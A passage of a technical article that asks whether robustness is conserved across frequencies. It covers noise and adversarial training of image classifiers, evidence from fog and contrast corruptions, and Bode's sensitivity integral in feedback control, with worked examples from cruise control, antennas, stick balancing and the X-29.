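The weights cancel, so the total is 1 however the classifier was trained. In the example, 2/14.5 + 0.5/0.58 = 0.14 + 0.86 before noise training, and 2/2.60 + 0.5/2.16 = 0.77 + 0.23 after. A classifier that ignores a band has an infinite flipping shift there, so that band adds nothing to the total. When the boundary isn't halfway between the classes, the identity still holds if we average each flipping shift over the two classes.

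This is an exact conservation law of the kind the strong claim needs, because a specified total is fixed in advance and no choice of weights can change it. The law holds only for linear classifiers, since a nonlinear model can have a curved decision boundary that isn't bound by it.

Even for linear classifiers, the conservation law is limited. It applies to the average example, and it doesn't determine the error rate, which rose on clean pictures and fell on noisy ones while the total stayed at 1. It also weights each band by its signal. The unweighted sum of 1/d over the two bands falls from 1.79 to 0.85, so by that measure noise training halved fragility. The sum falls because the low band has four times the signal of the high band, so lowering 1/d by one unit in the high band raises it by only a quarter of a unit in the low band.

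### Why adversarial training has a similar effect

Adversarial training adds no random noise, but in the two-band example it leads to the same weights. Suppose an adversary can move each picture by a distance of up to ε, divided between the bands in any way. The most damaging move is along the weights, and it lowers the score by ε times the length of the weight vector. The best classifier against this adversary maximises

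$$\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i-\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation within a class. Setting the derivative to zero shows that each weight must be proportional to m/(σ² + λ), with the same λ in every band. That is the rule for training on noise of variance λ. An adversary with a limit of about 0.63 produces λ = 1 and therefore exactly the classifier in the right-hand column of the table. Random noise of that variance typically moves a picture more than twice as far, about 1.4, because most of its movement is not in the direction that does harm.

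The example also predicts that attacks should shift toward low frequencies. The smallest change that flips a linear classifier's label is proportional to the weights, so the attack's energy is greatest where the weights are largest. Training on noise or against the adversary raises the low band's share of that energy from 0.2% to 41%.

Yin and colleagues found a shift toward low frequencies in CIFAR-10 networks. They attacked every test picture with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the pixels to increase the model's error, and averaged the spectra of the successful changes. For the naturally trained model, the energy of these changes was spread evenly across frequencies, which made them high-frequency compared with a photograph. For the adversarially trained model, the energy was concentrated at low frequencies, much as in a photograph. They caution that such spectra depend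 on how the attack is constructed.

A different attack gave the same result across more models. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, searched for the smallest change that would fool each of 17 CIFAR-10 models. They summarised the spectrum of each change by its half-power frequency, below which half of the energy lies. All the robust models, including two trained for robustness to corruptions rather than attacks, had lower half-power frequencies than the six baseline models. Models with lower half-power frequencies also took larger changes to fool.

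In a separate test on greyscale images, the team trained a network to classify images while matching activity patterns in mouse visual cortex. This lowered the half-power frequency from 0.44 to 0.32 cycles per pixel (a flat spectrum would give about 0.40) and more than doubled the average size of the smallest successful attack.

Li's team also directly tested which frequencies the models rely on, using hybrid images that combine the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of another from a different class. As the dividing frequency rises, the hybrid contains more of the first image, and at some point the model switches to that image's label. The network trained with the mouse data switched at a dividing frequency of 0.37, compared with 0.53 for its baseline, on a scale where 1 is the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent along one axis. The robust colour models also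 relied more on low frequencies. The hybrid test shows which information a model uses when nobody is attacking it, whereas the spectrum of an attack shows only where the model is easiest to fool.

Signs of the change also appear inside the networks. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) reports that adversarial training makes the filters in a network's first layer smoother, and that the share of low-frequency information in that layer's output rises during training.

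Smooth filters alone don't make a model robust to noise, however. In *Frequency Regularization*, Lu (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. The high-frequency energy in the weights grew to about 5.5 times its starting value without weight decay, but to only 2.4 times with it. The network with weight decay did better on low-resolution images, as expected if it relied more on low frequencies, but its accuracy fell faster under Gaussian noise. This looks like a weak counterexample, because weight decay shrinks weights at all frequencies and Lu's measure doesn't compare the high-frequency energy with the total. The network's reliance on low frequencies may not have changed very much.

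### Where the shift depends on the data

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) measured which frequencies in an attack most affected a model's output. On CIFAR-10, these frequencies shifted from high to low after adversarial training. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, they were already in the low-to-middle range before adversarial training, which only concentrated them further.

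The difference between datasets seems to depend on which frequencies contain their useful information. When Maiya and colleagues removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 model can classify well from fine detail, so it has more of that reliance to lose when trained on noise.

This result and Yin's heat map for ImageNet can both be right, although they seem to conflict. The natural model was robust only at the very centre of Yin's map, but the map covered only waves with up to 31 ripples in each direction, out of a possible 112. Much of what counts as high-frequency on it is therefore low or middling on the full scale that Maiya's group used.

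Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the changes to the training pictures had hardly any high-frequency energy, yet the network's resistance to attack grew most at high frequencies. They argue that small changes to the training pictures can hide a feature from the network, which then stops responding in directions the changes never touched. The two-band example suggests a partial explanation. Attacks depend on the network's current weights, so once the network relies less on fine detail, the attacks contain less of it too. The attacks may therefore lack high-frequency energy because the network has already become more resistant at high frequencies.

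Adversarial training also increased the flipping distances in general, not only at high frequencies, and Maiya and colleagues found that it made ImageNet models more robust across the spectrum. For a linear classifier with one number per band, this is impossible under the identity, because larger flipping shifts in every band would bring the total below 1. But in these experiments the attack could choose among many patterns within each band. The total, calculated from the lengths of the signal and the flipping shift in each band, is then at least 1 and can exceed 1 because a classifier may put weight on patterns that don't distinguish the classes. Training that removes this weight can make even a linear classifier more robust in every band at once, until the total reaches 1.

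## Does frequency explain the whole pattern?

If a perturbation's spectrum were all that mattered, training on noise with the same spectrum as fog should help a model cope with fog. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They measured the typical strength of fog's change to a picture at each spatial frequency, then built random noise to match:

$$\text{fog noise}=\sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\,U_{ij},\qquad z_{ij}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_{ij}^2)$$

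Each U is a single wave of unit size, and z is its randomly drawn strength. The standard deviation σ is set so that each wave is as strong, on average, as the same wave in real fog. The table shows percent accuracy on real fog.

| Fog severity | Natural training | Training on fog noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 87.3 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 81.2 |
| 4 | 90.7 | 71.8 |
| 5 | 74.3 | 46.3 |

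Training on fog noise made the model worse at every severity of fog. Averaged over the five levels, its accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 90.0% for the natural model and 71.9% for the model trained on ordinary Gaussian noise. Some of the loss may be a general drop in accuracy, since the model was already five points behind the natural model in the lightest fog. But its accuracy fell 45 points from the lightest fog to the heaviest, twice as much as the natural model's.

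The same model's Fourier heat map showed that it had become more robust to low-frequency waves. So a model can become more fragile to fog even while becoming more robust to the waves that make up fog. This counts against any conservation law that adds up errors over spatial frequencies, because the total wouldn't determine how the model performs on a real corruption.

Yin and colleagues suggest that an asymmetry in natural images is the cause. Most of a picture's energy is at low frequencies, so a model can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse structure. Their filtering experiments support this, since accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than high ones. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* reports a similar asymmetry on CIFAR-10, where removing up to 87.5% of the high-frequency components did not reduce accuracy.

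However, models can easily do without the very lowest frequencies, where fog is strongest. In the same CIFAR-10 tests, networks trained without the six lowest components, which hold 21 of the 1,024 numbers in each colour channel, were about as accurate as networks trained on whole pictures. Yin's high-pass filter also reduced the ImageNet model's clean accuracy very little. The model trained on fog noise learned to resist low-frequency waves but still lost 28 points in heavy fog. The asymmetry doesn't predict this result either, because a model that couldn't learn to ignore coarse variation should have gained nothing from fog noise.

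### What fog and contrast do to a picture

Fog noise copies the average energy of fog's change but not how that change relates to the picture underneath. The contrast corruption shows why this matters. It moves every pixel x towards the picture's average μ, keeping only a fraction c of the distance:

$$x'=\mu+c(x-\mu),\qquad x'-x=-(1-c)(x-\mu)$$

Lowering the contrast adds a scaled negative copy of the picture, so the power spectrum of the change is the picture's power spectrum multiplied by (1−c)². Low contrast therefore counts as a low-frequency corruption only because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. It weakens every frequency by the same proportion, so at c = 0.15 coarse shapes and fine textures both lose 85% of their amplitude.

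The two-band linear classifier from the previous section can't explain a loss of accuracy on low-contrast pictures. Lowering the contrast multiplies both of its inputs, and therefore its score, by c. The score keeps its sign, so the label doesn't change, whether or not the classifier was trained on noise. Yet Gaussian augmentation greatly reduced real networks' accuracy on these pictures. A shift in reliance from fine detail to coarse structure isn't enough to produce that loss; the network must also treat weak signals differently from strong ones.

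Brightening is close to a uniform shift, the lowest frequency of all, so it should become a serious problem if noise training simply moves fragility to low frequencies. But in Yin's CIFAR-10 results, brightening reduced the Gaussian model's accuracy no more than the natural model's. On ImageNet, Gaussian augmentation increased the accuracy lost to brightening by about one point and the accuracy lost to low contrast by almost seven. Brightening is a fairly weak test, because it does little harm to either model. Frequency does matter to some extent, since random tints at the lowest frequencies hurt Yin's noise-trained models more than the natural one.

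Fog combines fading with a disturbance that really is low-frequency. The benchmark's version adds a pale, cloudy pattern h to the picture and scales the result down to fit the range of pixel values:

$$x'=s(x+h),\qquad x'-x=s\,h-(1-s)\,x$$

If the haze is 1.5 times as strong as the brightest possible pixel, s is 1/2.5 = 0.4, and every wave in the original picture keeps only 40% of its strength. Fog noise can reproduce the cloudy pattern but not the fading, because independent noise adds to a picture without weakening the waves already in it. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* plots fog's spectrum on a logarithmic scale, which reveals changes at high frequencies that are too small to see on an ordinary scale. These changes are small in absolute terms, but the fine detail they affect is small too.

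### Do noise-trained models ignore faint signals?

A model trained on noisy images learns to treat weak variation as usually meaningless. Fog and low contrast weaken meaningful variation, so the model may discard it along with the noise.

Suppose the brightness on either side of an edge differs by 0.2, on a scale of 0 to 1. At 15% contrast, the difference is 0.03. A detector that ignores differences below 0.01 still finds the edge, but one that has learned to ignore anything below 0.1 misses it. Adversarial training could raise the threshold too. An attack that can change each pixel by 8/255, a common limit, can darken one side of an edge and lighten the other, creating or erasing a difference of about 0.06, so an edge of 0.03 is unreliable evidence for a model trained against this attack.

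This explanation accounts for both results of the fog-noise experiment. The model learned to ignore faint coarse variation, which made it more robust to slow waves but worse at recognising coarse shapes faded by fog. The explanation also fits Ford's contrast results, where the model trained on heavier noise failed at milder reductions in contrast. If the explanation is right, training on fog noise should also reduce accuracy on low-contrast pictures, but Yin and colleagues didn't report that result.

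*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) tested whether 88 existing networks could still classify grey pictures at 20% contrast, because such pictures were required for an experiment on a different question. Accuracy barely changed for 76 of the networks. The other 12 fell below 50%, including three adversarially trained ResNet-50s and older or smaller designs such as AlexNet and SqueezeNet. This shows that most ordinary networks tolerate a large loss of contrast. It is weaker evidence about adversarial training, because the cut-off was a fixed accuracy and adversarially trained networks usually have lower accuracy to begin with.

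*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that adversarial training significantly reduced robustness to contrast changes, rotation and uniform noise. The losses were largest in XCiT, a type of transformer, and minor in ResNets. Frequency alone doesn't explain the losses on rotation and uniform noise. Rotating a picture changes the direction of its waves but not their spacing. Uniform noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, as Gaussian noise does, so if only frequency mattered, adversarial training should have helped with it. Vision researchers often lower a picture's contrast before adding noise, to keep the result within the pixel range. If the test did this, the lower contrast may account for part of the loss on noise.

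There is also evidence against the faint-signal explanation. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that adversarially trained and ordinary networks lost accuracy to a similar degree when pixel values were pushed towards mid-grey. A threshold for faint signals should have hurt the adversarially trained networks more. The researchers scored each network only on pictures it had originally classified correctly, so differences in clean accuracy don't distort the comparison as they might in the 88-network test. The two studies used different datasets and different ways of fading the pictures, and neither settles the question.

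We can separate the explanations better by changing the training and measuring the effect on fog. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) took a network trained on AugMix, a blend of random image transformations, and fine-tuned it on pictures with altered contrast. Accuracy improved on fog, frost and brightness, while the error on clean pictures stayed at 11.8%. Average error over the 15 corruptions fell from 40.9% to 39.1%. Fine-tuning the same network on Gaussian noise and blur instead reduced the average much more, to 32.5%, but raised the clean error to 13.2% and worsened performance on low-frequency corruptions.

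Contrast changes and fog noise both have most of their energy at low frequencies, but training on contrast changes helped with fog, while training on fog noise hurt. The faint-signal explanation predicts this difference, since altered contrast trains a model to use weak patterns and fog noise trains it to ignore them. Contrast training also reduced errors on some noise corruptions and increased them on blur. A model that relies on faint detail may make more errors when blur removes it, but the gain on noise is harder to explain. The contrast and fog noise results are not fully comparable, because the two teams used different networks, datasets and starting models.

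*Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks* (2019) reports that suitable training made networks insensitive to contrast, even at extremely low levels, "with no side effects". That claim can only cover the side effects the researchers measured, and the networks weren't also trained for robustness to noise. Still, if an ordinary model can become robust to low contrast with so little loss of other performance, there is no fixed loss that every model must accept for that robustness.

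How faint a signal is to a model also depends on the size of the perturbation. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) trained three models on images at different contrast levels, with roughly equal clean accuracy. The higher-contrast images were generally harder to attack, and under one strong attack the model using the lowest contrast trailed the others by 33%. In several cases, however, doubling the contrast made the models easier to attack.

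The faintness and frequency explanations are hard to separate completely because fine detail is usually faint. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) comes closest. It trained networks on images that imitated how human eyesight develops, and varied sharpness and contrast sensitivity separately. Shape bias, the tendency to classify an object by its outline when its texture suggests something else, was 0.34 for the baseline network, 0.41 when only sharpness developed over time and 0.73 when contrast sensitivity did. The paper also found that strong signals mostly preserve an object's overall structure, while weak ones mostly carry texture. A model that ignores weak signals could therefore appear to rely on low frequencies even if it never selected by frequency.

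Both mechanisms probably operate in fog. The haze obscures coarse structure and leaves fine detail faint but fairly clean. A natural model can still use that detail, but a noise-trained model has learned to ignore it, both because it is fine and because it is faint. Low contrast adds no haze, so faintness is the more convincing explanation there.

### When ordinary training already favours low frequencies

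On some tasks, models depend on coarse structure even without noise training. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, networks trained on images of fabric, tissue and ground surfaces relied on a few low frequencies, which carry shading, background and camera effects, although the useful information in such images is mostly in fine, repeating patterns.

The researchers call this reliance a shortcut if removing the low frequencies from both training and test pictures improves accuracy on new pictures of the same kind. For ground surfaces, removing only the lowest-frequency component raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 69.0% to 76.0%, averaged over six training settings. The network had been using shading instead of better evidence because shading was easier to learn from.

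Such a network is very vulnerable to fog, but the size of the effect is unclear. The paper doesn't state whether the loss of up to 70% in light fog and the recovery of up to 40% are percentage points or relative changes, and it shows the fog results only in graphs. They are probably percentage points, because the paper gives the largest gain in clean accuracy as 10%. The best average for ground surfaces, 76.8%, is 7.8 points above 69.0%, which fits that maximum, but the relative improvement is 11%, which exceeds it.

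If the 70% means percentage points, it can only come from the tissue samples, because the fabric and ground-surface networks started below 70%. The tissue network started at about 84%, so a 70-point loss in fog would have left it at 14%, and guessing among the 14 classes gives 7%. A relative loss of 70% would have left it at 25%. The difference between points and relative change matters even more for the recovery, because a 40% relative improvement on accuracies that low would add only 6 to 10 points, rather than 40.

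On either reading, the low-frequency fragility wasn't a necessary trade-off for robustness to noise. Removing the shortcut improved accuracy on both clean and foggy pictures, so at least part of the fragility was avoidable. But accuracy in fog stayed well below accuracy on clean pictures, which the researchers attribute to fog's effect on high frequencies. Accuracy on blurred pictures rose in some cases and fell in others, because the networks now depended more on the detail that blur removes.

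Pretraining changes the pattern again. The researchers tested three large pretrained networks on ground surfaces by training a simple classifier on top of each. Removing low frequencies improved DINOv2's clean accuracy by up to 1.5% and its accuracy on corrupted pictures by up to 4%. For DINOv3, which is ten times larger, the first few removals barely changed clean accuracy. The accuracy of CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with text, dropped sharply. CLIP relied on low frequencies and couldn't make up for their loss, so this reliance wasn't a shortcut by the researchers' definition.

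Shrinking the ground-surface pictures from 224 to 56 pixels across raised the share of accuracy that depended on the lowest component from 28% to 47%. A frequency bias measured on one dataset at one resolution may therefore not hold for other datasets or resolutions.

### Frequency bias across many models

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ImageNet models that share the ResNet-50 design but were trained differently. They measured each model's low-frequency bias as its average accuracy on pictures that kept only the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of frequencies, divided by its accuracy on ordinary pictures. They measured high-frequency bias the same way, using pictures that kept only the highest frequencies. They then checked whether models that ranked higher on either bias also ranked higher on other tests.

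Across all 48 models, low-frequency bias had no meaningful correlation with performance on most tests. The exception was resistance to adversarial attack, which was higher in models that relied more on low frequencies. Among the adversarially trained models, those with more low-frequency bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary and corrupted pictures. High-frequency bias was associated with better results on everything except adversarial attacks, though the benefit levelled off or reversed after a certain point. Even the model with the strongest high-frequency bias correctly classified an average of only 9% of pictures from high frequencies alone.

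Shape bias did no better as a general predictor. Models that relied more on shape were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Shape bias and low-frequency bias were also less alike than researchers often assume. Their correlation was 0.66, but one model trained on pictures with misleading textures had a higher shape bias than the baseline (0.81 versus 0.21) and a lower low-frequency bias (0.56 versus 0.63).

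*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence that several assumptions about bias and robustness are wrong. The study does undermine the idea that a preference for low frequencies makes models more robust in general. But it doesn't refute a trade-off between robustness to noise and robustness to fog, because Gavrikov and Keuper averaged 29 types of corruption together, along with a set of naturally difficult photographs. If low-frequency bias helps with noise and hurts with fog, the two effects could cancel in the average and leave no correlation. Testing the trade-off would require separate correlations for fog, contrast and noise across the same 48 models.

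## What does Bode's sensitivity integral conserve, and why?

The strong claim is true only if there is a total that no training method can change. Control engineering has had a theorem of this form since 1945, when Hendrik Bode published it in a book on feedback amplifiers. The theorem concerns disturbances that vary in time, so in this section "frequency" means how quickly a disturbance rises and falls, rather than how quickly brightness varies across an image.

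### A feedback loop

A car's cruise control is a feedback loop. The driver sets a speed, the controller measures the actual speed, and if a hill slows the car, the controller opens the throttle. The hills are the disturbance, which is slow on a long, gentle hill and fast over a string of short rises.

Suppose that without cruise control, the hills would make the speed rise and fall in a regular wave d. With cruise control on, the speed varies by y instead. The controller reacts to y, and its reaction changes the speed by −L times y. Here L is the loop gain, the combined effect of the sensor, controller, engine and car on a wave that travels once around the loop. The remaining variation is therefore

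$$y=d-Ly,\qquad\text{so}\qquad S=\frac{y}{d}=\frac{1}{1+L}.$$

S is the sensitivity function. Where its size |S| is 0.1, feedback removes 90% of the disturbance. Where |S| is 2, feedback doubles it.

L varies with frequency. At each frequency it is a complex number whose magnitude gives how much the loop changes a wave's size and whose angle gives how much the loop delays it. On a long hill the controller has time to react, so L might be 9 and S would be 0.1. On a string of short rises, the extra power may arrive half a cycle late, when the car is already speeding up on the way down, which makes L negative. If L is −0.5, S is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so the car's speed varies twice as much as it would without cruise control.

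At L = −1, S is infinite and the loop oscillates without any disturbance. A large |S| therefore also means that the loop is close to instability. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists two bad properties of feedback: it can cause instability, and it carries the sensor's measurement noise into the system.

### The theorem and its conditions

Engineers write L as a function of a complex variable s and set s = jω to find its value at frequency ω, where j is the square root of −1 and ω is in radians per second (1 rad/s is about one cycle every six seconds). A pole is a value of s at which L becomes infinite. Each pole p corresponds to a motion, proportional to e^{pt}, that the system can make without feedback. If the real part of p is negative, the motion dies away, like the swing of a hanging pendulum with friction. If the real part is positive, the motion grows, like the fall of a broomstick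 balanced on end, and p is called an unstable pole.

The theorem is

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega=\pi\sum_k \mathrm{Re}(p_k),$$

where the sum covers the unstable poles of L. If L has none, the integral is zero.

ln|S| is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. If L is stable, the graph of ln|S| on a linear frequency scale has equal areas above and below zero. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the curve down in one place raises it in another. If L is unstable, the area above exceeds the area below by π times the sum of the unstable poles' real parts. *What's New is What's Old* (Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy) reports that Bode's original theorem covered only the stable case and that Freudenberg extended it to unstable systems in 1985.

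The system must be linear, so that doubling a disturbance doubles the response, and time-invariant, so that a disturbance produces the same response whenever it occurs. The closed loop, meaning the system with feedback, must be stable. L must also fall at least as fast as 1/s² at high frequencies.

Without the last condition, the total can change. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, work through the loop gain (s + 1)/s², which falls only as 1/s. The integral is −π/2, so feedback reduces disturbances more than it amplifies them. More generally, a loop gain that behaves like K/s at high frequencies lowers the total by πK/2. With L = k/(s + 1), |S| is below 1 at every frequency, and raising k reduces it further at all of them.

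Physical machines rarely allow this. Chen points out in *Principles of feedback design* that motors commonly take a force or torque as input and produce a position or velocity. Getting position from force takes two integrations over time, so L falls as 1/s². Velocity takes only one, but any lag in the sensor or the motor's electronics makes L fall faster.

### Where the constraint comes from

The usual proof relies on Cauchy's theorem. If a function is analytic (smooth in the complex sense) on and inside a closed path, its integral around that path is zero. *Proofs of Bode's Integral Theorem* (Chen, 2023) applies the theorem to ln S.

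The first step is to find where ln S is analytic. It is not analytic where S is infinite or zero. S is infinite at the poles of the closed loop, none of which has a positive real part because the closed loop is stable. S is zero at the poles of L, where L is infinite. If L has no unstable poles, ln S is analytic throughout the right half of the complex plane, where the real part of s is positive.

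Next, take a path that runs up the imaginary axis from −jR to jR and returns along a semicircle of radius R through the right half-plane. By Cauchy's theorem, the integrals over the two parts add up to zero. On a very large semicircle L is tiny, so ln S = −ln(1 + L) is close to −L. If the size of L there is at most c/R², then the semicircle, whose length is πR, contributes at most about

$$\pi R\cdot\frac{c}{R^2}=\frac{\pi c}{R},$$

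which vanishes as R grows. The integral along the imaginary axis must therefore be zero too.

On the imaginary axis, s = jω, so this integral covers all frequencies, positive and negative. The imaginary part of ln S is the angle of S, which has opposite signs at ω and −ω and so cancels in the integral. The real part, ln|S|, is the same at both. Twice the integral of ln|S| over positive frequencies is therefore zero, which proves the theorem for a stable L.

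The controller's details affect the shape of ln|S| along the axis, but any controller that meets the conditions gives the same total because the argument doesn't depend on those details. The 1/s² condition matters because if L fell only as K/s, the semicircle's length would grow as fast as L shrank, and its contribution would not vanish.

An unstable pole p makes S zero at p, inside the path, so Cauchy's theorem no longer applies directly. Frazzoli (2011), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral*, cancels the zero by multiplying S by (s + p)/(s − p), shown here for a real pole. This factor has magnitude 1 everywhere on the imaginary axis, so it leaves |S| unchanged at every frequency. On the large semicircle, however, its logarithm is close to 2p/s, which falls too slowly for its integral to vanish. This adds 2πp to the integral over all frequencies, and therefore πp to the integral over positive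 ones.

Emami-Naeini and de Roover prove the result without Cauchy's theorem. They show that for a stable L, the integral equals π/2 times (the sum of the closed loop's poles minus the sum of L's poles). If L falls at least as fast as 1/s², feedback moves the poles but can't change their sum, so the integral is zero. The next example shows why the sum stays fixed.

### A loop with one adjustable number

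For example, L = k/(s(s + 1)) could describe a motor that turns an antenna, with a controller that applies torque in proportion to the pointing error. The engineer chooses k, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to the error. L has poles at 0 and −1. Neither has a positive real part, so the integral is zero, even though the pole at 0 is on the border between stable and unstable.

The sensitivity function is

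$$S=\frac{s(s+1)}{s^2+s+k},\qquad |S(j\omega)|^2=\frac{\omega^2(\omega^2+1)}{(k-\omega^2)^2+\omega^2}.$$

The closed-loop poles are the two solutions of s² + s + k = 0. Their sum is −1 for every k, because it depends only on the coefficient of s, and k appears only in the constant term. The poles of L also sum to −1, so the difference between the two sums is zero, and the integral stays at zero however strongly the controller reacts.

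Feedback reduces disturbances at frequencies where |S| < 1. The ω⁴ and ω² terms on the two sides cancel, leaving 2kω² < k², or ω < √(k/2). The table gives |S| for a weak and a strong controller.

| Frequency (rad/s) | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.11 |

When k rises from 1 to 10, feedback helps at frequencies up to 2.24 rad/s instead of 0.71 rad/s. At 0.1 rad/s, the remaining disturbance falls from 10% to 1%. But the peak amplification rises from about 1.47 (at 1.17 rad/s) to about 3.35 (at 3.24 rad/s). Wind that pushes the antenna back and forth every two seconds (about 3 rad/s) now moves it three times as far as it would with no feedback.

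The areas below and above the zero line are both about 0.85 with k = 1 and about 4.26 with k = 10. The stronger controller therefore produces five times as much improvement and deterioration on the logarithmic scale. Neither the sum of |S| nor the sum of its square stays constant.

### Stein's "dirt" and usable bandwidth

Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, complained in a 1989 lecture that his field had never named the quantity that Bode's theorem conserves. The printed version, Stein (2003), proposes calling it "dirt" because engineers would rather not have it. Stein compares a control designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. He worried that engineers using automated design software specified the shape of the ditch and didn't look at where the dirt had piled up until they switched the system on.

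The integral runs over an infinite range of frequencies, so a designer could satisfy the law by spreading the amplification too thinly to matter. In the antenna example with k = 10, the area to spread is 4.26. Spread evenly from 2.24 to 100 rad/s, it would amplify disturbances in that range by only 4.5%. Extending the range to 1,000 rad/s would reduce the amplification to 0.4%.

Stein replies that a thin layer of amplification requires very precise control at high frequencies. To hold |S| at 1.045, the controller must keep |1 + L| at 1/1.045 over the whole range, so L has to follow a particular curve closely even where the hardware behaves unpredictably. Machines bend, motors lag and computers sample at a limited rate. Above some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, engineers can guarantee only that L is small and shrinking. ln|S| is close to zero there, so almost all the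 amplification has to fit below that frequency. If the antenna's available bandwidth ended at 5 rad/s, an area of 4.26 would require an average amplification of about 4.7 between 2.24 and 5 rad/s.

The theorem alone thus forces some amplification but no particular peak. The peak also depends on a hardware limit, which is an empirical fact about machines.

#### Broomsticks and aircraft

Stein applied this to balancing a stick on the hand. A stick with its mass at the tip has an unstable pole at p = √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ℓ is the stick's length, so shorter sticks fall faster. Suppose that a person can react accurately up to a bandwidth Ω and manages to keep |S| equally low at all frequencies below it. Bode's integral then gives

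$$\Omega\ln|S|=\pi p,\qquad |S|=e^{\pi p/\Omega}.$$

Stein put Ω at about 2 cycles per second, or 12.6 rad/s. The lowest possible peak in |S| is then 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.2 for a 30-centimetre stick and 12 for a 10-centimetre stick. When |S| is 12, L is within 1/12 of −1, so an error of about 8% in the person's reaction can make the loop unstable.

Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, reach the same conclusion from the delay in human reactions. They study the complementary sensitivity function, T = 1 − S, which measures how strongly noise in what the person sees disturbs the stick. If the person looks at the stick's mass or above it, the peak of |T| is at least e^{τp}, where τ is the reaction delay. With their typical delay of 0.3 seconds, this bound is about 2.6 for a one-metre stick and 20 for a 10-centimetre one. Looking lower raises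 the bound further. Short sticks are harder to balance, as anyone can check with an extendable pointer, but the exact figures depend on a much simplified model of a person.

The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, posed the same problem at greater cost. It was unstable in flight, with a pole at 6 rad/s in some conditions. Its hydraulic actuators were usable up to about 70 rad/s, but its computers and the bending of its fuselage limited the available bandwidth to about 40. The designers wanted |S| to be small at low frequencies and to rise in proportion to frequency up to 3 rad/s. The lowest peak comes from holding |S| flat from there to 40 rad/s. Bode's integral then requires

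$$40\ln|S|_{\text{peak}}-3=6\pi,$$

which gives a peak of about 1.7. Stein's own figure was about 1.75.

This was too high for the usual safety margins. Military specifications required the loop to tolerate an extra delay of 45 degrees, an eighth of a cycle, but Stein's best realisable version of the design tolerated only 35. Several teams had used advanced software to search for an acceptable controller and found none. A short calculation at the start would have shown them that none existed. The aircraft flew only under a special exemption. Stein concluded that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole.

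#### Systems that first move the wrong way

In some systems, a designer couldn't spread the dirt thinly even with unlimited bandwidth. Some aircraft, for example, dip briefly when the pilot starts a climb, because the tail has to push down to raise the nose. L is then zero at some point z in the right half-plane, so S equals 1 there whatever the controller does. For a stable L and a real z, Emami-Naeini and de Roover's version of the constraint becomes

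$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,\frac{z}{z^2+\omega^2}\,d\omega=0.$$

The weight shrinks as frequency rises, and half of its total lies below z. Amplification far above z gets little weight, so it can't offset reductions at low frequencies, and the designer has to accept more amplification near or below z. Stein knew of these constraints but left them out of his lecture because he considered limited bandwidth more important in practice.

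### A fixed total and a variable amount of harm

Bode's integral weights every frequency equally, but real disturbances are stronger at some frequencies than at others. Amplifying frequencies where there is no disturbance does no harm, so engineers can reduce the actual error even though the integral is fixed.

Ruth and colleagues simulated the controller of a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns a satellite by changing speed. Raising the controller's bandwidth from 50% to 150% of its nominal value raised the peak of |S| from 1.34 to 3.29. The faster controller suppressed slow disturbances better, but the simulated disturbance also had a component near 1.5 rad/s, where feedback amplifies disturbances. The slowest controller let through the least disturbance overall.

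The same thing happened with SORCE, a satellite launched in 2003 to measure the sun's radiation. Its engineers first made the controller as fast as the normal safety margins allowed. Detailed simulations showed that most of the remaining pointing error came from noise in the star trackers, the cameras that measure the satellite's orientation. This noise had such a large effect because it fell in the frequency band that feedback amplified. Halving the bandwidth greatly improved the pointing, and SORCE had flown with a reduced bandwidth for seven years when Ruth and colleagues wrote.

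Neither case violates the theorem. The engineers could accept less reduction of slow disturbances, and in exchange they got less amplification at the frequencies where the noise was. Total error can therefore differ between designs even though the integral is conserved, and some designs are better than others.

### Nonlinear controllers and limited information

Most real loops are at least slightly nonlinear, and a controller may receive its measurements over a noisy or slow connection. The proof above then fails, because a nonlinear system doesn't have a single S that multiplies each wave separately. Researchers have instead defined sensitivity by dividing the power spectrum of a signal inside the loop by that of the noise entering it, and taking the square root.

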